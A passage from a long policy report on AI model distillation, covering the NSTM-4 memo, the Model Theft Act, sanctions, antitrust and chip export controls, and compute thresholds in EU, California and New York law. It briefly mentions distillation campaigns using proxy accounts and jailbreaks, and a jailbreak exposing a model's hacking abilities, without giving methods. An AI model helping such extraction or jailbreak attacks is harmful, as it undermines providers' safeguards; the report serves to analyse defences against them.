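| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Introduced 15 April | Would require an investigation, a public list and a vote on export restrictions, and allow sanctions | Nobody unless enacted |
| Bill on federal guidance | October | Would have the government's standards agency, NIST, write guidance on distillation attacks | Nobody unless enacted |

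NSTM-4 is the memo in which Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns. It accepts ordinary distillation as legitimate and objects to unauthorised campaigns that use proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract a model's capabilities. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists four commitments:

1. Tell US AI companies which foreign actors are distilling their models, and how.
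2. Help those companies coordinate their defences.
3. Work with industry on best practices for detecting and stopping the campaigns.
4. Explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

The September advisory partly carries out the first and third of these by describing the developers' methods and recommending defences. The fourth commits the government only to exploring penalties. The memo doesn't name any companies (Defense One, 2026).

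Kratsios made fairly modest claims about what distillers gain. According to Asia Times, he wrote that their models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can do about as well on some benchmarks at much lower cost. This fits the laboratory results. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that he also wrote that distillers can undo mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". A developer can retrain a student's political answers, but experiments suggest that distillation may also pass on the teacher's leanings.

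The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July. Two penalties are under discussion. If the Commerce Department puts a company on the Entity List, suppliers need a licence to export US technology to it. Blocking sanctions, which the Treasury administers, freeze a company's US assets and bar Americans from most dealings with it.

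Adding a company to the Entity List may not stop it from distilling American models. The Commerce Department added Z.AI in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but according to the US agencies, Z.AI was distilling American models by mid-2026.

### How the Model Theft Act would work

Two Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced the bill in the House. The original text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), sets out the following process, though the House Foreign Affairs Committee later amended the bill:

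1. **Assessment.** Within 180 days of enactment, the State Department and other agencies would determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from closed American models, which had supplied accounts for this purpose, and which governments had helped.
2. **Report.** Within 210 days, the Commerce Department would send Congress the findings, then update them annually for three years.
3. **Public list.** The State Department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" naming those that had conducted or directed attacks in the past year.
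4. **Entity List review.** Also within 210 days, a committee of officials would vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, along with affiliates linked to them by at least 50% ownership.
5. **Sanctions.** The President could block an offender's property and transactions, with exceptions for food, medicine and humanitarian aid.

Either of the last two steps could end without a penalty. The officials would have to vote but could reject a listing, and the President "may" impose sanctions but doesn't have to.

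As introduced, the bill requires the vote only for attacks that take place after the first assessment is finished, so the campaigns that prompted the bill would not trigger it. A company could avoid the vote by stopping its attacks before then. The President could still sanction the company for earlier attacks, and the Commerce Department could still use its existing power to add it to the Entity List.

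### What counts as an attack

The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to develop or improve another model. The attacker must also get around access controls, use false credentials, or break terms of service that forbid such training. The definition sets no minimum scale, so a foreign developer that gives its real name, pays full price and trains on a few hundred answers could count as an attacker by breaking those terms.

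The definition covers any foreign person or organisation that carries out an attack, including those outside China. If a Swiss university trained a model on OpenAI's outputs today, the way Stanford's Alpaca team did, it might qualify for the public list. The bill would not apply to the Alpaca team itself, because Stanford is American.

Providers' logs don't show what a customer did with the outputs, but officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their number, pattern and timing, including whether the requests coincided with another model's development schedule. The government could then name a company without proof that any of its models had learned from the outputs.

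The bill separately covers foreign resellers that knowingly supply accounts to get around a provider's location limits. It exempts services that only help people in countries such as China reach the internet for free expression.

Some critics support the bill's aim but want a narrower bill. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing laws are probably too weak against state-affiliated campaigns, but that the bill could discourage legitimate research. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that critics object to basing federal sanctions on terms of service because these are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. One proposal is to define an attack as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

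That change would still cover the conduct Anthropic describes but exclude the honest customer and the Swiss university. Neither definition clearly covers a company that buys recorded conversations from someone else, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, because the buyer doesn't send requests to the model.

### Has the bill passed?

The committee approved the amended bill on 22 April by 43 votes to 0. The Lobby's tracking page for the bill, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, shows no vote by the full House. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, published on 15 November, Hansen (2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill and the government to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which suggests that neither had happened by then.

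Just Security reported that the Model Theft Act might become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its version on 22 July, while the Senate was stalled on its own. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists more than 300 amendments for the House debate, none about distillation. The Act could still have been in the text before those amendments, or the two chambers could add it when they negotiate a final version.

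The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, including pay for the equivalent of five full-time employees. The office expects the government to deny more export licences under the bill, but it expects very few additional people and companies to be affected.

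In October, lawmakers from both parties proposed the narrower bill on NIST guidance. It would also bring industry together to work on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). This approach avoids the dispute over whom to punish but would add little deterrence.

### Measures that are not about distillation

In October 2026, the US government imposed sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act over trade secrets that an engineer had taken from Google, not over distillation. The act targets significant theft of trade secrets, and taking a company's internal files is a much clearer example of that than buying a model's answers. To use the act against a distiller, the government would have to argue that the distiller had obtained something secret, and no court has yet decided whether distillers do.

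The order that civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI is a procurement rule that applies whether or not a Chinese company trained its model on an American model's outputs. November's chip rule concerns access to computing power, not distillation.

### China and other governments

China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the American charges in July. By September, China was warning of "countermeasures" if the US tried to constrain its AI models, Martindale reports. The threat is somewhat credible because China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, during its 2025 trade dispute with the US.

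In the July talks in Chengdu, Chinese regulators were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but this may have little practical effect because it is unclear whether anyone owns a model's outputs. A commitment to act against fake accounts and stolen API keys would be easier to check and would not require the two governments to agree on who owns the outputs.

Both governments accept distillation as a technique, and China's industrial policy encourages it, so they disagree mainly about what Chinese companies did and whether it was theft.

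The United States sought help from other countries through the State Department and the September advisory, but neither the European Union nor any US ally appears to have announced sanctions or a law aimed at distillation. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, but they assessed the model's hacking abilities, not how Moonshot had trained it.

Allies may also question whether the US position is consistent. Klaassen (2026) objects in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that Washington calls it fair use when American laboratories train on the world's writing, but a "malicious attack" when Chinese laboratories train on American outputs. The usual reply is that the objection to distillation is about fraud, but that doesn't justify a sanctions law that also covers customers who only broke a contract.

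### The case for tougher action

Supporters of stronger measures argue that the accused companies gain a lot from distillation and risk very little. The Just Security article says private defences can't change this, because a provider can close accounts but can't seriously penalise a company abroad. It recommends starting with the Entity List, then moving to sanctions against the laboratories and the proxy services that supply them.

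The article also defends making sanctions optional rather than automatic, because a President who can delay or withhold them has leverage to get a company to close its fake accounts and make verifiable commitments.

Other supporters want to link the response to computer chips. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo, calls for specific penalties and for further policy on distillers' access to advanced chips. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports the Model Theft Act partly because it sees distillation as a way around US chip export controls.

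The argument about incentives is strong, but penalties would work only if they mattered to the companies penalized. Z.AI's case suggests that the Entity List alone may not be enough. Just Security also cites research suggesting that capabilities taken by a few Chinese laboratories spread to others through published methods and open-weight models. If so, sanctioning those few laboratories wouldn't stop others from using what the laboratories had already released.

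### Thin public evidence

The US government has asked other countries to act on accusations but has not published its evidence. Even Just Security, which favours escalation, acknowledges that the public record doesn't show how important distillation is to any one laboratory's work. It hopes the bill's assessment would fill that gap, since the report to Congress would have to be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex.

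The public list could name companies without giving the evidence against them. As introduced, the bill bars the State Department from including a provider's confidential information in the list without permission. Much of the evidence would probably come from the providers, which compete with the companies they accuse. The Taiwanese report describes a proposal to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. The summary would let an accused company respond to the evidence, and could still leave out account details and detection methods.

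### Burdens on American companies

Industry groups have warned that the bill could burden cloud companies. If the Commerce Department put a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List, American cloud providers, API resellers and model platforms that deal with it would have to screen customers and check for affiliates. Blocking sanctions would also affect payments, hosting and licensing.

Blocking a Chinese developer's property would also create legal uncertainty for American companies that have built products on its open-weight models. If the President blocked Alibaba's property, for example, a company running a free copy of Qwen on its own servers would need to know whether it could keep using the model, download an update or pay Alibaba for support. Paying for support would be the clearest violation. It is less clear whether the company could keep using the copy it already has, because no money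 or new software changes hands.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the costs to be small, but only because it assumes that sanctions would affect few entities. Alibaba makes Qwen and also runs a large cloud business, so sanctions on it alone could disrupt many customers. Just Security suggests giving companies time to end existing arrangements and issuing general licences, which permit a category of transactions without individual applications.

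### Can competitors share information?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may each see only part of a distillation campaign. They already exchange some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But according to an April Bloomberg report cited by Just Security, they share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and courts judge many of them by the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits. According to Just Security, narrow exchanges of security information, such as signs of a fraudulent account network or a new attack method, would probably pass this test. The companies' lawyers would still have to assess each exchange, which would slow the response to a campaign that can move to new accounts within a day.

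Sharing technical warning signs carries less antitrust risk than jointly deciding whom to serve. If one provider tells another that 500 accounts share a payment card, the second can investigate and make its own decision. If all the providers agree to reject anyone on a common list, they could be accused of a group boycott, especially if the list includes honest start-ups that want to compete with them.

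Neither NSTM-4 nor the Model Theft Act as introduced settles whether competing companies can share information about distillation without violating antitrust law. In the memo, the government promises to help companies coordinate, but a memo can't change antitrust law. The bill would set up a confidential channel from companies to the Commerce Department, but it wouldn't protect direct exchanges between competitors.

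The Law Reform Institute, one of whose staff wrote the Just Security article, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for joint guidance. The two agencies said in a similar 2014 statement that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress passed a law protecting such sharing the following year. The Institute's request follows the same order, with guidance first and legal protection later. Guidance would be quicker, but only a law would protect companies if a later administration withdrew the guidance.

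## Does distillation undermine chip export controls and compute thresholds?

Distillation weakens both, to different degrees. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China to keep a lead in computing power. A developer in China that trains on an American model's answers gets some of the benefit of that power without owning the chips, but it still needs chips to pretrain and run its own model. Compute thresholds attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set number of operations (FLOP). They are easier to stay under because training on a teacher's text adds almost nothing to a student's total, and even a strong teacher such as GPT-5 may fall below one of the main thresholds.

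### How much computation does a student need?

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and writing text with one takes about two. If a student with 32 billion parameters trains on one billion tokens of a teacher's text, the cost is

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The teacher's compute is harder to estimate because the sizes of Claude and GPT are secret. The table assumes that the teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token and that the student was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, the figure Alibaba reported for its Qwen2.5 models.

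| Stage | FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes one billion tokens | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
| Student trains on them | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
| Student's earlier pretraining | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 3.5% |
| Total | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 3.5% |

Pretraining accounts for nearly all of the total. With a teacher ten times as large, the teacher's line would rise to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, but the total would not change at this precision. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the student would have to train on another 34 trillion tokens. Even the 28.8 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June, at 2,000 tokens each, would add only about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP.

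If an Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak, then by the same figures one H100 could do the distillation step in under six days. The pretraining would take 1,000 of them 100 days, but a developer that downloads an open-weight base model skips that stage. The distillation text takes up about four gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Running the student for customers can take more compute than training it. A service that generated a trillion tokens a day with this model would use 6.4 × 10²² FLOP daily and exceed the compute used for pretraining in about 54 days. Reinforcement learning after distillation can also take a lot of compute, because the model has to make many attempts at each problem.

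### Does distillation defeat chip controls?

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* concludes that distillation undercuts chip export controls "at the software layer". It quotes Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, who called China's lack of advanced semiconductors the "central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI. American laboratories use much of their computing power to find out what works, through failed experiments and reinforcement learning. A good answer from the finished model contains some of what they learned, and customs officers can't inspect it as they would a shipment of chips.

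Anthropic, by contrast, argues that the same campaigns support the case for export controls. It says people wrongly took the fast progress of Chinese laboratories as evidence that the controls had failed, when that progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It adds that extraction at scale also requires advanced chips, so restricting chips limits both ordinary training and distillation.

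Distillation only partly undermines chip export controls. The provider's chips generate the answers, and the distiller needs very few of its own to train on a billion tokens of them, so the controls do little to limit the distillation step. But the distiller still has to pretrain a large base model or wait for someone else to release one, and then run the finished model for its customers. Chip controls do limit its ability to pretrain and run models. Anthropic has long supported these controls, and it competes with the companies they restrict.

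A third view is that distillation changes little, because student models trail their teachers and most of China's gains come from engineering and better data. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters something close to this. According to AsiaOne, the Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who distilled o1 in 2024 warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for more advanced companies to make breakthroughs.

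### The gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index

If distillation defeated chip controls, the gap between American and Chinese models should have shrunk as distillation spread. The table compares the best model from each country at five points in time, using scores from Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index.

| Date | Best US model | Score | Best Chinese model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
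| January 2025 | o1 | 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 3.0 |
| July 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 144.8 | 2.7 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 8.6 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 10.7 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 |

The gap roughly quadrupled between July 2025 and April 2026, when US agencies say five of the six accused developers were distilling American models. It then halved when Moonshot released K3. The scores are uncertain by two or three points in either direction, so the first two gaps could be almost anything from zero to six points.

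K3 impressed people who expected China to be further behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the part of a program that users see. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary index score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, as the White House says, the effect was not large enough to lift K3 above that line. Earlier distillation could still have helped steepen the line.

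By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the American record to 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is 17 points above K3, but K3 is a July model. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester that uses a different index, provides a fairer comparison. It scored Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, at 47, in twelfth place, according to Qi Ruifeng's December 2026 commentary on the Chinese site iFeng.

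Part of that drop came from a change in the test. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in late October with more software engineering, scientific work and unpublished questions, and Qi notes that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. Earlier that month, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. One would expect a fall from fourth to twelfth on harder, less familiar tasks if models had practised on the kinds of question older benchmarks contain, which distillation encourages, but also if they were simply weaker at long tasks.

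K3's hacking results show a similar contrast. In July it was five points behind Fable 5 on the general index, but it scored 32.2% overall in the British and American institutes' joint test, where the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

### Measuring the lag in months

Points are hard to interpret, so analysts often convert the gap to time. Epoch AI estimated that between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14.

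The estimated time gap between Chinese and American models depends on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 describes three: counting back to the American model just above the Chinese one, counting back to the one just below it, or comparing smooth trend lines. R1 came out 34 days after o1, the American model just above it, and 130 days after o1-mini, the one just below it. For K3, the same two methods give gaps of about four and five months.

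Distillation would also produce a lag of several months on the index, even if the student copied its teacher perfectly. The developer can't collect a model's answers until it has access to the model. It then has to train on those answers, test the result and release it, and by then the American company may have a newer model. The persistent gap is therefore weaker evidence against distillation than it first appears, and it doesn't help much in choosing between the first view of chip controls and the third.

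### China's computing capacity

The United States has far more computing power than China. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of new computing power has been installed in the United States and about 10% in China.

The United States has seven times China's computing capacity, so China would need nearly three doublings to reach the current American level. Bogaart and colleagues found that the computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. If both countries grew at that rate, China would need about two years to catch up to where the United States is today, yet Chinese models have usually been about seven months behind American ones.

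Distillation is a reasonable explanation for the difference, but there are several others. Chinese developers rent chips in other countries, so counting only the chips in China understates what they use. They also get chips illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, and Just Security cites a senior US official who said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. American companies also use much of their capacity to serve customers, which doesn't raise their index scores. Methods also spread through published papers, and learning them this way requires no chips.

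### Why convergence does not show cause

Two countries' model scores can converge for reasons unrelated to training on each other's outputs. Chinese models would have gained on American ones if DeepSeek had found a more efficient design, if Alibaba had rented more chips in Singapore, or if OpenAI had postponed a release by two months. The index would show the same change in the gap in each case.

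The American lead seems to have grown since July, but this doesn't show that the defences against distillation that providers added from August onwards slowed China's progress. Qi instead suggests recursive self-improvement, in which companies use their best models to build the next ones. That would help whoever is already ahead and has the most computing power. Release dates could also explain some of the growth, since Anthropic and OpenAI both released major models in the autumn.

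Events in 2027 may not settle the question either. Providers tightened access to their models between August and November, and the US government tightened access to chips in November. If Chinese progress slows, both sides of the argument will be able to cite the slowdown as evidence.

### The November rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company could not legally buy the best American chips but could often rent them. Since 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, has required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that the requirement still applied, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia could buy the chips and sell computing time to a Chinese company such as Moonshot.

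A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- **Remote access.** Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
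- **Size.** "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- **Later changes.** A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before it transfers them to this use.
- **Existing customers.** Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
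- **Five more countries.** Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

The government says it aims to stop companies from using American chips in third countries "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Data centres must also check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

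The rule's size limit seriously hinders building a large new base model abroad but hardly hinders distilling into an existing one. An H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so the limit of 12 million equals about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, these could train the 32-billion-parameter student on a billion tokens of teacher text in 11 minutes. Pretraining that student from scratch would take them about 130 days, and training a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on 30 trillion tokens would take nearly two years.

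The restriction on renting chips also seems inconsistent with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which in January eased direct sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. The revision replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case licence review. A Chinese laboratory could in principle get permission to import chips that it can no longer rent freely in Johor.

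### Effects on Moonshot and Z.AI

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all of its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. One of them said Z.AI might have to postpone GLM-5.5, which was already late, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Both are forecasts from anonymous sources, and The Business Times carried the report on 26 November, a week after the rule took effect.

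Moonshot's estimate is still evidence against the idea that distillation has made chip controls pointless. US officials accuse the company of distilling 18 models. If they are right, it has had plenty of text from American models to train on, yet it expects to take at least twice as long without foreign chips. This also supports Anthropic's claim that distillers depend on chips, though more for building and running models than for extraction.

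Moonshot may not suffer the total loss of access it fears, because BIS can grant licences, data centres can stay below the limit, and smuggling will probably continue. The market seems to have begun adjusting. Asian data centres have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour, though that fall could have other causes.

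### Controlling access to models as well as chips

Chip controls don't prevent distillation through an API, so some controls would have to apply to the models themselves. The US government has tried two kinds.

In January 2025, the Biden administration required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes. In May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally removed the control on weights. Keeping that control would not have prevented output distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights.

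The second kind restricted who could use a model. According to Fortune (2026), the temporary controls on Claude Fable in June 2026 also covered Mythos, a more restricted Anthropic model, and came after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that exposed Mythos's hacking abilities. The government also initially told OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. These decisions were about cyberattacks, but such restrictions also prevent companies without access from collecting a model's answers.

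Delaying general release is probably the most effective way to slow distillation, and the most expensive. If a developer needs four or five months to turn a rival's new model into an improved one, releasing that model only to trusted partners for the first two months could delay the developer by up to two more. The provider would lose two months of sales to everyone else, and its partners would have to keep their accounts secure. Proxy services can get around cheaper measures, such as identity checks on heavy users. A per-account volume limit would have to be very low, because a billion tokens is only 500,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, which a distiller can spread over hundreds of accounts.

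Access controls and chip controls complement each other, because tightening only one gives developers more reason to seek what the other restricts. A Chinese developer without access to the latest models has to do more of its own reinforcement learning and data generation, which takes more chips. A developer without chips has more reason to train on other models' outputs.

### How laws count a distilled model

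The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which models face the strictest requirements, and New York has passed a similar law. None of these laws was designed mainly to address distillation, and they count it differently.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider has to test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. One of the Act's recitals lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities that count toward the cumulative total, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers follow it. The 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP that the teacher uses to write the student's data therefore counts toward the student's total. The recital does not mention the far larger amount of computation used to train the teacher.

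Counting the compute the teacher uses to generate its outputs makes almost no difference. The 32-billion-parameter student reaches 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP either way, about a third of the threshold. A company that only fine-tunes someone else's model is even further from having duties. The guidelines treat it as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For this student, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 6,000 times what the distillation takes.

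California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes. A company that distils into a downloaded base model therefore has to count the base model's pretraining. The definition doesn't mention the compute used to generate training data. The example student falls short of the threshold by a factor of 29.

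The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of those if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely. California's law has no distillation clause, so New York's may have been removed in the amendments, and summaries of the 2025 bill may be out of date.

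Even the original clause would not have covered many student models. At $3 an hour for an H100, training on a billion tokens costs about $400. The example student would exceed $5 million only if the cost of its pretraining, about $7 million, also counted, and a company that downloads the base model doesn't pay for pretraining. The clause also applied only if the teacher was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

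### Teachers below the threshold

Because of that last condition, New York's original clause would not have covered a student whose teacher was trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, however much the student learned. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put it below that line, though Epoch labels the figure speculative. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of its 2026 models had also used under 10²⁶ operations.

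More estimates from Epoch AI show that the link between compute and capability was already loose in 2025. The estimate for Grok 4 is also speculative.

| Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | China | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 141.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
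| Grok 3 | United States | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | United States | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored six points higher than Grok 3 with about one-eightieth of the compute. It and two other models in the table were below even the EU's threshold. Distillation may have contributed, and US agencies accuse Moonshot of using it for K2. But gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI made itself, used about as much compute as K2 and also scored higher than Grok 3. Better training methods would be weakening the thresholds even if nobody distilled a rival's model, and distillation speeds this up.

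### What could replace a compute threshold?

Testing what a model can do is the most direct alternative, because the result doesn't depend on how the developer trained it. EU law already allows this to some extent. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, including benchmark results. Choosing the test is difficult, though. K3 looked close to the frontier on a general index but far behind it on hacking, and a Kimi model fell eight places when an index was revised. A law about cyberattacks should therefore use cyber tests, and regulators would have to keep replacing them as models improve. Developers also know before training starts how much computation they plan to use, but they learn what the model can do only afterwards.

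Legal duties could instead depend on which teacher model was used, as in New York's original clause. This reflects the worry that a student acquires dangerous skills without the safeguards, but regulators would have to know who the teacher was. Companies that distil without permission have reason to hide it, and tests of the student give uncertain results. Legislators would also have to decide how much distillation counts. A thousand reasoning traces can change a model's mathematics scores a lot, while web pretraining data may include millions of chatbot answers that the model's developer never requested.

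Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's would catch too many models. If GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, every student of GPT-5 would exceed the EU's threshold, including a 7-billion-parameter model that a university trained for a few hundred dollars. Dividing the teacher's compute among all the text it writes would count too little. If GPT-5 wrote a quadrillion tokens over its lifetime, a billion of them would account for 6.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than the student's own fine-tuning.

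A fourth option is to regulate companies by their size. SB 53 does this in part, reserving its strictest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If such duties covered all of a large company's capable models, the company could not avoid them by distilling a large model into a smaller one. But they would not apply to a small company that distils a dangerous skill into an open-weight model.

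Capability tests seem the best basis for the heaviest duties, and regulators could use a low compute threshold to determine which developers have to take the tests. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP that counted the base model's pretraining would include the example student and leave out most academic projects that start from small models. Regulators could also ask developers to disclose which models' outputs they trained on. Dishonest companies would lie, but a false statement to a regulator is easier to punish than a breach of another company's terms of service.
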